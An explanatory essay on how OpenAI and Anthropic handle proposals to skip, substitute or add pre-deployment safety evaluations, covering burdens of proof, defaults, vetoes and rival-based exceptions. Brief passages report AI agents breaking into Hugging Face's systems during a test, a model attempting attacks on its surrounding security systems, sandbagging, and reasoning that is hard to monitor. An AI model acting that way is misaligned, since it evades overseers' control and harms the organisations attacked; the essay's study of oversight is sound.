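# How AI developers review proposals to depart from standard pre-deployment evaluation

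## What is standard pre-deployment evaluation, and what counts as departing from it?

Pre-deployment evaluation is the testing and review that a company does on an AI model before releasing it. Some tests measure dangerous abilities, such as hacking, while others measure how well the model's safeguards withstand misuse. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both run automated tests alongside red-teaming, in which people try to get round a model's safeguards. Kumari reported in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* (November 2026) that much of this testing still happens inside the companies.

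A developer's standard evaluation consists of the tests and reviews that its own rules require before it releases a model or an update. A departure is any proposal to do something different. Downward departures reduce, shorten, replace or postpone required evaluation. Upward departures add tests or safeguards, or hold back a release that the standard process would allow.

Developers set out their standard evaluations in safety frameworks, which are published rules that link dangerous capabilities to required tests and safeguards. Anthropic (2026) dates the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, to September 2023. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) followed that December. Laws now affect these frameworks. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit Californian and European requirements,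 while keeping the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. But the company that writes a safety framework also applies it and can rewrite it, so it makes most decisions about departures internally.

This section uses the second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, dated 15 April 2025, as its example. It still seems to be in force, though OpenAI has announced changes. In July 2026, during a test, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The next month, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) promised to "evolve" the framework, and Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) described this as a rewrite. OpenAI does not appear to have published a replacement by mid-November. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the company's new model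 Astra had reached the framework's highest danger level, and its link to the "Preparedness Framework" still led to the April 2025 version.

### One release, step by step

Before releasing a new model, OpenAI staff must first determine whether the company's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies. The framework covers any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold, unless an existing report on safeguards already deals with the risks. Covered deployments include every frontier model meant for outside users, major changes in how people can use an older model, such as publishing its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and small updates that bring an unexpectedly large jump in ability. If it is unclear whether the framework applies, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) decides. This internal group of OpenAI leaders reviews evaluation results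 and makes recommendations to the company's leadership.

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a model would meaningfully raise the risk of severe harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model at High significantly increases the risk from existing ways of causing severe harm. In biology, that means giving someone with only basic technical training real help in making a known biological or chemical threat. A model at Critical introduces a way of causing severe harm that has no ready precedent, for instance by enabling an expert to develop a dangerous new pathogen. OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before release for models at High, and during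 development as well for models at Critical.

Anthropic's AI Safety Levels (ASLs) differ slightly because the number describes the protections. Under the October 2024 version of its policy, once a model reached certain capability thresholds, Anthropic had to upgrade to the ASL-3 Security Standard, which concerns theft of the model, or the ASL-3 Deployment Standard, which concerns its misuse. Anthropic comprehensively rewrote the policy in February 2026 and added regular Risk Reports that quantify risk across all its deployed models.

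At OpenAI, a model covered by the rules next goes through Scalable Evaluations, which are automated tests of abilities that stand in for the real danger. Each test has a preset score that indicates the model may have crossed a threshold. OpenAI explains in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that automation matters because it now releases improved models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. Who runs the tests is now disputed. According to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, and OpenAI replied that the team remains.

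Staff compile the results into a Capabilities Report and send it to SAG, which can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for a Deep Dive. A Deep Dive is slower and more expensive, and can involve experts probing the model by hand, laboratory studies, or outside organisations making their own assessment. OpenAI promises outside evaluation only when it judges that a release warrants deeper testing, and only "when available and feasible". In November 2026 it also gave staff from four outside organisations a standing role as "embedded assessors", though critics quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) called their access very narrow.

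OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) shows what the capability stage involves. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, an automated test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because some of those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built a second set from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did far better on these than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws in the process. Experts then tested it on a hardened web browser and a hardened operating system, where it found more unknown flaws and chained them into complete attacks. OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached Critical in cybersecurity.

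All of these tests aim to measure the most the model can do. OpenAI runs them on a version that almost never refuses a request, with the most powerful settings and the best available supporting software. It still treats the results as a lower bound on what users may later get the model to do.

Safeguard tests come afterwards and measure whether the protections work. In OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat a model's refusals), Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also counts a model's own good conduct as a safeguard, so it built tests, modelled on the Hugging Face break-in, that gave a model the chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its task. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, attempted this in 56% of the tests and Astra in none.

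OpenAI once blurred the line between capability tests and safeguard tests by re-running the capability tests on the model with its safeguards switched on. OpenAI described this method as flawed in its 2025 change log. A low score from a safeguarded model is ambiguous, because the model may lack the skill, or the safeguards may have hidden a skill that a more persistent user could bring out. For the same reason, developers still need to measure capability when safeguard results are good. Low capability is a better reason to require fewer safeguards, since a model that really cannot help with a weapon needs little protection against people who want one.

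For a model at or above High, staff then write a Safeguards Report. It lists the ways severe harm could occur, matches each with protections, gives evidence of how well these work, and estimates the remaining risk. SAG can say it is confident that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk and recommend release, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose others. It sends its recommendation to OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, who makes the final decision. The board of directors can reverse that decision.

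The last step is publication. For major releases, OpenAI commits to publishing the scope of its testing, the capability results and its reasons for going ahead, with redactions where it considers them necessary. On 3 September 2026, the day it released Astra, OpenAI published a short summary, *Safety overview* (2026), and a longer system card (a technical report on a model's tests). The summary included at least one unwelcome finding, that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor for bad intentions than its predecessor's.

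Astra also exposed a gap in the framework. In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level, and that in cybersecurity it would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards for that level. It paused some training and delayed parts of Astra's development, but it set out the safeguards for a Critical model in a pre-release announcement, apparently without first revising the framework.

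Checks during development and internal use now matter too, not only checks before release. The Hugging Face break-in happened during a test, before any release decision. The UK government's AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) describes risks as "now emerging earlier, during AI development itself". OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, accordingly sets out separate protections for research, internal use and external release.

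### Five ways to depart

A small developer's rules might require an automated set of biology questions and two weeks of red-teaming by outside experts before every release.

The developer shrinks one of its released models into a cheaper version for phones. A product manager argues that the small version is still the same model, the review group agrees, and nobody tests it. The group has made a scope decision, a ruling on whether a model or update falls under the standard evaluation. OpenAI similarly presumes that if a model stayed below its High capability threshold, smaller copies of it ordinarily need no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to believe that their capability has risen significantly. A test result would be the best evidence of such a rise, but ruling a model out of scope makes testing less likely.

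An exception, or waiver, excuses one release from a requirement that stays in force. For example, if the red team falls ill after eight days of testing, the head of safety might let the model go out anyway, but only to 500 vetted customers until the team finishes the other six days. The limit on customers is a compensating measure, a safeguard accepted in place of the requirement the release did not meet.

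A substitute test serves the same aim as the required test but uses a different method or material. For example, staff might discover that the biology questions have leaked onto the internet and propose using a new set instead. The new set may well be better, but the change is still a downward departure because it replaces required evidence with evidence whose reliability nobody has yet established. OpenAI had a similar worry about ExploitBench and ran a new set in addition to the old one.

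A developer can also depart from the standard evaluation by adding a test or hold. For example, a model passes both requirements, but one of the red-teamers notices strange answers about laboratory equipment, which the biology questions do not cover. She asks for ten more days to investigate, and the company postpones the release.

The fifth possibility is that the developer changes the rule, for example by deleting the red-teaming requirement for all models below a certain size. Small models are then released without red-teaming, and no one has to ask permission. Such changes can come quickly. Anthropic put four versions of its policy into effect between 24 February and 26 May 2026, and the last one revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. A rule change can also follow a missed requirement. Anthropic finished a round of evaluations three days late in 2024 and then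 lengthened the permitted interval from three months to six.

The same proposal can often take more than one of these forms, and the choice affects what outsiders can find out later. If the developer had released the phone model under an exception, the requirement would still exist on paper and, with decent record-keeping, so would a note that this release did not meet it. After a scope decision or a change of rule, the phone model complies with every rule that applies to it, even though the safety consequences of not testing it are the same.

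### The burden of proof and the default

The burden of proof for a proposed departure specifies who must show what, to what standard, and by when. The default is what happens while the proposal is undecided, including when the deadline passes without an answer.

OpenAI's August 2026 rule for monitoring alarms covers training and testing, not release, but it specifies who must show what, to what standard, by when, and what happens if they can't. When software monitoring a model's activity detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. Those teams have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The default is therefore to let the activity continue for the first half hour and to stop it after that. If OpenAI had instead required the teams to prove that the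 alarm was real before pausing anything, the activity would continue on the same inconclusive evidence.

The burden of proof for an ordinary release is less exact. Before a High-capability model is released, staff must show that its safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk, and the test is whether SAG is confident that they do. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, objected that the sections on safeguards generally leave out any level of assurance, which makes the framework a weak commitment. The objection is fair, because OpenAI plans to set a pass mark for each safeguard case by case, and the framework fixes none in advance. When the company reported that Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, it gave no pass mark, so readers could not tell whether the rules required 80% or 99%.

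By default, a High-capability model cannot be released until it has adequate safeguards. But leadership can decide without SAG's participation, so SAG cannot delay a release simply by failing to reach a view.

The same company can require different evidence for upward and downward departures. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026 that its tests could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. As a precaution, it classified the model as possibly having this dangerous capability and extended monitoring to all use of Astra with tools. The possibility was enough to justify stricter treatment, but OpenAI needed a positive finding that the safeguards were sufficient before releasing the model. Anthropic's policy has stated since April 2026 that the company may pause development whenever it thinks fit, without first showing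 that a threshold has been met.

It can also be harder to add tests than to skip them. Even at OpenAI, SAG promises to keep its requests for further action as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible", which somewhat discourages requests for a broad extra round of tests. In the invented company, the product manager might be able to waive the red-teaming with a single email, while the red-teamer who wants ten more days has to prove to the chief executive that the strange answers are dangerous. She can't prove that without the ten days, so the model is released on schedule.

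## Who has to show what when a departure is proposed?

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published a general procedure for asking to skip a required safety test. Their frameworks don't specify who can grant an exception or what standard an applicant would have to meet. Both companies also leave a lot to judgement, including which releases are covered, which tests to run and when the safeguards are good enough. Staff who want to test less may therefore not need an exception, and whoever makes those judgements is in effect deciding on departures too.

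OpenAI was still using the danger levels of its April 2025 Preparedness Framework in November 2026. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, the company applied the Critical rating on 5 November to GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers the company's legal duties, sets a much lower threshold for severe harm, which includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. The relevant text for Anthropic is version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July.

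### Does the release need testing?

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers a deployment if it has a "plausible chance" of reaching a capability threshold, which is a low bar. Someone who wants the tests run only has to show that the model might be dangerous, while someone who wants to skip them has to argue that there is no realistic chance of danger or that an older report already covers it. OpenAI does not specify what evidence would be enough for either argument, or which side wins if the evidence is weak.

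It is often clear that the framework applies, as with a new frontier model for outside users. The framework also covers an agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own) that OpenAI uses only internally, if it is a substantial advance on earlier systems. Changes to an existing model are harder to judge. For example, if OpenAI wants to let customers fine-tune a model (train it further on their own data), the model comes back under the framework if the old reports are no longer "reasonably applicable". A product manager might point out that the underlying model is unchanged, and a safety researcher might reply that customers could train it to stop refusing requests.

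OpenAI does not specify who has to bring an unclear case to SAG for a ruling. A product team that is confident its update is out of scope has no ambiguity to report. OpenAI promises to document the reports SAG receives, along with SAG's decisions and reasoning, so a ruling should leave a record. OpenAI makes no such promise about a team's own conclusion that it didn't need a ruling, so someone checking later might find no record of an update that a team wrongly judged out of scope.

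A quick test could settle some of these cases with less work than a full assessment. OpenAI's legal framework provides for "lighter-touch" evaluations when the company releases an updated model or has reason to believe that a model's risks have materially changed. Staff use the results to decide whether the model needs more safeguards or an updated Model Report, which records its risk assessment. But OpenAI says only that it "may from time to time" run these tests, so a team can skip one without breaking a rule.

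Under the same framework, OpenAI decides every six months whether the Model Reports on its most capable models need updating. It can leave a report unchanged if the model's abilities have not materially changed, if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the European code of practice, or if OpenAI plans to release a more capable model in less than a month. The exemption for an upcoming release is easy to claim because it depends on a plan, and OpenAI sets no new deadline for updating the old report if the release slips. For models under the EU's AI Act, OpenAI must also update the report, without waiting for the six-month check, if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for accepting the risks.

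### Which tests are enough?

The OpenAI framework doesn't list the automated tests it requires or set pass marks for them, so staff can swap one biology test for another without breaking any rule. They must give SAG the results and any "noteworthy observations" that affect how to interpret them. A careful team would include the change of test in those observations. SAG could then object, but nobody has to show in advance that the new test is as good as the old one.

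If the scores stay below the preset levels, SAG can recommend taking no further action, so automated tests can be the only capability tests a model gets. Anyone who wants a Deep Dive has to convince SAG that the automated results leave an important question unanswered. OpenAI promises "periodic deeper dives" to check that its automated tests still work, but doesn't say how often. A test could therefore stop tracking the real danger and still be used to clear models until somebody becomes suspicious.

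A high score isn't conclusive either. SAG makes a "holistic judgment" from all the evidence, including how reliable the test methods are. Staff might argue that the model scored well only because the questions had leaked into its training data. OpenAI adds in its legal framework that some tests are good at ruling out danger but poor at establishing it. A model that knows no virology is unlikely to help anyone make a virus, but one that does well on a virology exam might still be of little use in a laboratory.

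This leaves a range of results where nobody can say whether the model is over the threshold. OpenAI has treated some such models as over it, and later did the same for Astra. This precautionary classification puts the burden of proof on whoever thinks the model is harmless. But OpenAI cites it in its legal framework only as an example of past caution, and has not committed to doing the same every time.

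OpenAI takes a similar approach to sandbagging, which is when a model performs worse in a test than it would in real use. One "potential response" it lists, also not a firm rule, is to assume a "conservative upper bound" on the model's ability. Staff who couldn't get a trustworthy result would then have to plan for a more capable model than the test appeared to show.

OpenAI has gone further for the risk of manipulation, such as the use of a model to interfere in elections. It thinks monitoring after release may deal with this risk better than evaluation before release, and describes its approach as exploratory. Its rules replace a test with a safeguard for this whole category of risk, so no individual release needs an exception. There is a reasonable case for this, because influence campaigns depend on how many people use a model and how they use it, which is hard to reproduce in a test.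 But monitoring can only find a campaign that has already begun.

One safeguard can also substitute for another. In illustrative guidance for models at High, OpenAI describes three arguments that staff can make: that malicious users can't get dangerous help from the model, that monitoring will catch them in time, or that they won't get access at all. Staff need "one or more" of these for every plausible known way of causing severe harm. A model with weak refusals could therefore pass if only trusted customers can use it.

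GPT-6 Cyber is an example of why a developer might want this flexibility. It would be useless for its purpose if it refused to exploit security flaws, so OpenAI restricted who could use it. CNA reported that a small group of vetted customers got it first, with wider access for approved customers over the following weeks. Under OpenAI's rules, this limit on customers can count as part of the ordinary case for release, as long as SAG and the company's leadership accept that it is enough. Stricter rules might require an exception, with the limit as a compensating measure.

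### Who can overrule whom at OpenAI?

The leadership that SAG advises also appoints its members and chair. Members serve for one year, and leadership can reappoint them. The chair makes any final decisions SAG needs to make, so SAG does not have to vote. If most members wanted a Deep Dive and the chair thought it unnecessary, the chair's view could go forward as SAG's recommendation.

OpenAI lets its leadership decide without the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) so that SAG cannot "filibuster." This is reasonable, because SAG could otherwise block a release indefinitely without ever giving its reasons. But the clause is much broader than it needs to be to prevent that. OpenAI could have let leadership go ahead only after SAG missed a deadline, or required leadership to explain why it couldn't wait. The clause has no conditions, and on a literal reading the chief executive could approve a release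 before SAG had seen any results.

However, the clause removes only the review. The rules would still require the automated tests, and a High model would still need adequate safeguards. The framework's fast track speeds up SAG's work when a severe risk develops rapidly, but it does not offer a quicker way to release a product.

The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board can review leadership's decisions and ask for reports. But OpenAI does not require the committee's approval before a release, so leadership's decision stands unless the board reverses it. The board could still order the company to switch off a model that runs on OpenAI's own servers, but if OpenAI had published the weights, other people would already have copies.

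Employees provide another check. They can request a summary of the test results and of SAG's recommendation, with limits for very sensitive information, and they can report suspected violations. An employee who requests the summary could therefore learn that leadership had rejected SAG's advice.

OpenAI's legal framework puts a clearer burden on the people who want to release. Staff must write down why the remaining risks are acceptable and list the foreseeable conditions under which that justification might fail. If the risks exceed acceptable levels, OpenAI will not deploy the model without further safeguards. The list of conditions gives people something definite to check later. For example, if a justification assumed that no one had found a reliable jailbreak, it would need another look as soon as someone found one. But OpenAI decides what level of risk is acceptable, and it takes advice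 from SAG and outside experts only "as available and appropriate".

Since November 2026, OpenAI has also described a safety review that a model must pass before it moves from research to internal use, and again before external release, so by default the model stays where it is at each stage. OpenAI writes that determinations in this process "may be reviewed" with SAG, whereas the Preparedness Framework makes SAG responsible for reviewing every deployment in scope. The looser wording might just be a simplification for a public announcement, but if OpenAI means it literally, SAG's involvement has become optional.

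### Can OpenAI lower its safeguards because a rival did?

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework comes closest to an explicit exception in its provision on marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to what already exists in the world. OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires if another company develops or releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection. It must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, then judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other company's, and share information to show that they are.

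Suppose a rival releases a model that gives beginners real help in making a known pathogen, and simple jailbreaks defeat its refusals. OpenAI has a similar model with much stricter filters, which also block many legitimate biologists. A product manager proposes loosening the filters, arguing that a terrorist would simply use the rival's model.

OpenAI would first have to confirm that the rival's model really is that capable and that its protections are that weak. A few screenshots of alarming answers would not be enough, because the answers might be wrong in ways that only a virologist would notice. OpenAI would probably need to test the rival's model in much the same way as its own. OpenAI does not specify who has to do this or what would count as rigorous. If the evidence is inconclusive, OpenAI's existing safeguards stay in place by default.

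The overall risk is harder to judge. Suppose the rival's release has raised the yearly chance of a severe attack from 1% to 3%, and looser filters at OpenAI would raise it to 3.1%. If such an attack would kill 5,000 people, the extra 0.1 percentage points would mean five more deaths a year on average. The framework does not settle whether that is a meaningful increase or, as the manager could argue, a negligible one. Nor could anyone estimate the probabilities this precisely.

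The requirement to stay more protective than the rival limits how far OpenAI can reduce its safeguards. OpenAI included it to avoid a "race to the bottom", in which each company cites the others to justify weaker protections. But if the rival has almost no safeguards, OpenAI could drop most of its own and still meet this requirement, and only the requirement about overall risk would prevent it from doing so. OpenAI would also find it hard to prove that its safeguards are better than the rival's if the rival keeps them secret.

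The public acknowledgement is the easiest condition to check, and it would at least let outsiders challenge OpenAI's reasoning. OpenAI does not say whether the acknowledgement must come before the change, and it does not commit to restoring the old safeguards if the rival later fixes its model.

The clause covers only the level of safeguards that OpenAI requires in the affected area of capability, and does not permit less testing. OpenAI would still have to run its automated tests and compile a Capabilities Report, and without those results it could hardly judge how much its own model adds to the overall risk. A manager could not use the clause to justify cutting a week of red-teaming in response to a rival's release.

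A rival's release can also affect OpenAI's decisions less visibly. When SAG judges whether safeguards are sufficient for an ordinary release, it considers, among other things, the "baseline risk from other deployments". OpenAI doesn't require an announcement when this factor changes SAG's mind. Lowering the required level of safeguards differs in principle from deciding that a given set of safeguards meets it, but SAG could reach much the same result either way. Outsiders would be sure to hear about it only if OpenAI used the marginal-risk clause.

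OpenAI's legal framework has no matching clause about rivals. OpenAI would still have to keep a covered model's remaining risk within acceptable levels, however careless other companies had been.

### When does Anthropic have to make its case?

Anthropic publishes its main safety document, the Risk Report, every three to six months rather than with each release. Each report covers released models, as well as models that Anthropic uses only internally if they could pose much greater risks than earlier models, either through sabotage by the model itself or by automating research. Any internal model that does large-scale research with full autonomy is covered automatically. Anthropic sets a coverage date for each report, up to 30 days before publication, and can leave models it deploys after that date for the next report.

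If a report has a coverage date of 1 January and comes out on 31 January, the next is due by the end of July, so a model released on 2 January might not appear in a Risk Report for almost seven months. Anthropic also publishes system cards for individual models, but it describes Risk Reports as more structured and as assessing overall risk more fully.

When Anthropic publicly deploys a model that it considers significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed, it must publish an analysis of the new model's risks. For a model that it uses only internally, it must publish the analysis within 30 days of determining that the model's risks significantly exceed those it has already analysed. Because the 30 days start at that determination rather than when staff begin using the model, a slow assessment delays publication.

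Anthropic's version of a scope decision is thus whether a model is "significantly more capable". If it isn't, the model needs no analysis of its own outside the regular reports. Anthropic sets no numerical test, and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, makes judgement calls about how to interpret it. It is debatable whether to compare models on general ability or on the particular abilities that matter for weapons and sabotage, since a model that is only slightly better overall might have improved a great deal at one dangerous task.

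Anthropic's policy does not set a fixed list of tests. The company writes that it can't yet specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. Since 2024 it has preferred to ask for safety arguments rather than prespecified tests, partly because its best tests change often. Replacing a test therefore requires no permission. The staff who write the Risk Report must describe the evidence they used and what they concluded from it. A weak substitute should weaken their argument, but this safeguard works only if the report's reviewers know enough to notice.

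Anthropic's rule for departing from its own safeguards relies mostly on later disclosure. When a Risk Report describes a safeguard, the company must either keep to that description or track and report noteworthy deviations, usually in the next Risk Report. Suppose a report describes a filter on biology questions, and Anthropic switches the filter off for a week because of a fault. The reporting rule doesn't require anyone to approve this in advance. If Anthropic considered the lapse noteworthy, it would have to report it later and explain how it affected the overall risk. The company also says it should make a "strong attempt" to stop lasting changes from significantly increasing risk, but this expectation doesn't cover temporary changes, even though a week without the filter could be long enough for someone to misuse the model.

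### Who approves Anthropic's case?

Anthropic's experts draft the Risk Report, and other employees look for weaknesses in it. The company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too. The chief executive and the RSO then make the final decision on whether the risk assessment is adequate and on any plans that depend on it. Because Anthropic names both as decision-makers, the RSO has a stronger formal position than SAG has at OpenAI. Anthropic doesn't specify what happens if the two disagree.

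The standard also differs from OpenAI's, which is whether safeguards have sufficiently minimised the risk. Anthropic has to explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks, so it could in principle accept a substantial risk for a large enough benefit. It promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant risks in absolute terms, even if other companies' models are just as dangerous.

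Anthropic also separates what it plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For models that could help a well-funded team develop new biological weapons, it recommends that developers make a strong argument that such teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to apply at least its existing ASL-3 protections to a wider range of uses. If those protections fall short of the recommendation, it doesn't need an exception, because it never promised to meet the recommendation on its own. But it must discuss in its Risk Report whether it has crossed the threshold and, where relevant, whether it meets the recommended standard.

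Anthropic justifies this by arguing that one careful developer cannot keep the world safe alone. If it paused while others continued, the company says, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. This could well be true in some situations, but every developer can make the same argument, and each is likely to overestimate how much the world would suffer from its absence.

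Anthropic has a stricter procedure for cases where the risk from the whole industry is high and it justifies going ahead partly by pointing to the risks that other developers already impose. It must compare its models and safeguards with its competitors', explain how the comparison affected its decision, analyse the benefits of continuing, and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. When the argument plays a major role in the decision, the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a role in governing the company, must both explicitly approve the Risk Report, as well as the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer.

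This gives the board and the Trust the power to refuse, which OpenAI's marginal-risk clause does not give in advance to anyone outside its leadership. But they approve a Risk Report, which mostly covers models already in use. The policy does not specify whether Anthropic would have to withdraw a model if the board or the Trust rejected the report. Their approval would do most to prevent harm if Anthropic sought it before release, but the policy's timetable doesn't guarantee that.

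### Which way does doubt about competitors count?

Some of Anthropic's commitments to delay depend on what other companies are doing. Two of these commitments apply to a "highly capable" model, meaning one that can replace the company's entire research staff at competitive cost or that contributes to a dramatic acceleration in AI progress.

If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and release until it has a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. If instead it has strong evidence that all the competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments, Anthropic promises to match or exceed their overall protection, again delaying if necessary. Anthropic will also make a significant effort to match any competitor's safeguard that is much better than its own and no more costly to adopt,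 but it won't necessarily delay development or release to do so.

OpenAI's marginal-risk clause requires good evidence about competitors before the company can reduce its safeguards, whereas these commitments require such evidence before Anthropic is obliged to delay. If both companies had incomplete and contradictory information about a rival, OpenAI would have to keep its safeguards at full strength because it couldn't confirm that the rival's were weak. Anthropic wouldn't have to delay under either commitment, since it couldn't establish that it had a clear lead or that its competitors were all careful.

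Doubt will probably be common, because companies keep much of this information secret. Anthropic expects that it often won't know enough to tell whether one of its scenarios applies. Its commitment to delay when it is in the lead is also easier to end than to trigger. The commitment takes effect when there is clear evidence that no competitor is close, but it ends once Anthropic "no longer" believes it has a significant lead.

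Anthropic can still pause in other cases, and it writes that it would "strongly consider" doing so. Someone at Anthropic who wanted a pause could cite that sentence, but they would have to persuade the company's leaders on the merits, because no rule makes delay the default.

### What changes if several people have a veto?

In September 2026, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for successful attempts at a task. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the training is safe enough. OpenAI called this an "aspirational north star" and described its guidelines as initial.

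According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news article about the proposal, the guidelines would let any one of several senior people veto a run, including the head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. The research leaders responsible for the run would be accountable for the safety case and for the response to any incident, and the company would take this into account in their performance reviews.

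This is a much heavier burden than persuading SAG and the chief executive, because the people who want to train must convince every reviewer.

Suppose, for illustration, that a run needs approval from three reviewers, each of whom would wrongly approve half of all dangerous runs and correctly approve 90% of safe ones. If they make their mistakes independently, all three will approve a dangerous run only 12.5% of the time. But all three will approve a safe run only about 73% of the time, so the developer would hold back more than a quarter of its safe runs. It might well accept that, since it can usually revise the safety case and try again, but it might not be able to undo the effects of a dangerous run.

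The reviewers' mistakes are unlikely to be independent, though. They work for the same company, read the same documents and would all suffer if it fell behind its competitors. The commentator Zvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, would also give vetoes to the board and to members of the technical staff, so that the power isn't concentrated at one level of management. This also seems right to me because people with different jobs and incentives are less likely to miss the same problem.

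What happens when a reviewer doesn't answer also matters. Zvi lists the guideline as one about approvals by senior leadership. If a run needs everyone's approval, a reviewer can hold it up by not answering, which is the power OpenAI denied to SAG. If the reviewers have only a veto, the run continues when they don't answer. The difference would matter most to a chief scientist with a long safety case to read and a training run due to start the next morning.

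The proposed guidelines apply to reinforcement learning, not to the internal or external deployment of a model, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The head of safety could therefore have a veto over a training run but only an advisory role in releasing the model it produced. OpenAI has begun to put the ideas into practice, and by November it had listed safety cases among its new processes. It has not announced that it will extend the individual vetoes to releases.

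### The rules side by side

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the AI evaluation organisation METR, counts twelve developers with safety frameworks, including OpenAI and Anthropic. In the table below, "not specified" means that the framework has no rule on the point. "Not checked" means that the comparison does not cover those four companies, which may have their own exception procedures.

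| Proposed departure | Who proposes | Who decides | Standard | Default while undecided | Made public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: treat a release as out of scope | Not specified | SAG, if the case is ambiguous | No plausible chance of reaching a threshold, or an existing report covers the risks | Not specified | No specific duty |
| OpenAI: rely on automated tests alone | Not specified | SAG advises, leadership decides | Scores below preset levels, and SAG's overall judgement | Automated tests must still come before release | Scope of testing, for major releases |
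| OpenAI: decide without SAG | Leadership | Leadership; the board may reverse | None | Leadership's decision stands | No specific duty |
| OpenAI: lower safeguards because of a rival | Not specified | Leadership; the board may reverse | Confirmed weakness at the rival, no meaningful rise in overall risk, and safeguards still better than the rival's | Existing safeguards stay | Yes |
| Anthropic: deviate from safeguards in a Risk Report | Not specified | Not specified | A strong attempt to avoid a significant lasting rise in risk | The deviation can go ahead | Yes, if noteworthy, usually in the next Risk Report |
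| Anthropic: go ahead mainly because others impose similar risks | Experts who draft the Risk Report | Chief executive, RSO, board and Long-Term Benefit Trust | Benefits justify the risks, with added analysis of competitors | Report lacks approval; effect on models already in use not specified | Yes, with possible redactions |
| Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |

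## How does the burden of proof affect when a safety response comes?

The surer a developer has to be that an AI model is faulty before it holds the release, the longer a faulty model is likely to stay on schedule or in use. The hypothetical example below uses invented numbers to give a sense of how much longer.

Staff suspect that a new AI model has a particular fault, and initially put the chance at 5%. The odds are the probability that the fault is real divided by the probability that it isn't, so they start at 1 to 19. If the fault is real, each day's evidence multiplies the odds by 1.5.

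Logarithms turn this repeated multiplication into addition. The natural logarithm of the odds, called the log-odds, is −2.94 at 5%, 0 at 50% and 2.94 at 95%. Multiplying the odds by 1.5 adds 0.405 to the log-odds. The number of days until a hold starts is the distance from −2.94 to the required log-odds, divided by 0.405 and rounded up.

| Probability the rule requires | Log-odds at that level | Distance from −2.94 | Distance ÷ 0.405 | Hold starts after | Probability by then |
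|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −2.20 | 0.75 | 1.8 | 2 days | 11% |
| 50% | 0 | 2.94 | 7.3 | 8 days | 57% |
| 95% | 2.94 | 5.89 | 14.5 | 15 days | 96% |

With the same fault, tests and staff, the hold comes 13 days later under the 95% rule than under the 10% rule. If the release is due on day 5, only the 10% rule stops it in time. Under a 99% rule, the hold would not come until day 19, and if staff had to be completely certain, it would never come.

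### What does it cost to act early?

At a probability of about 10%, the suspicion is wrong nine times in ten, so nine holds in ten are needless.

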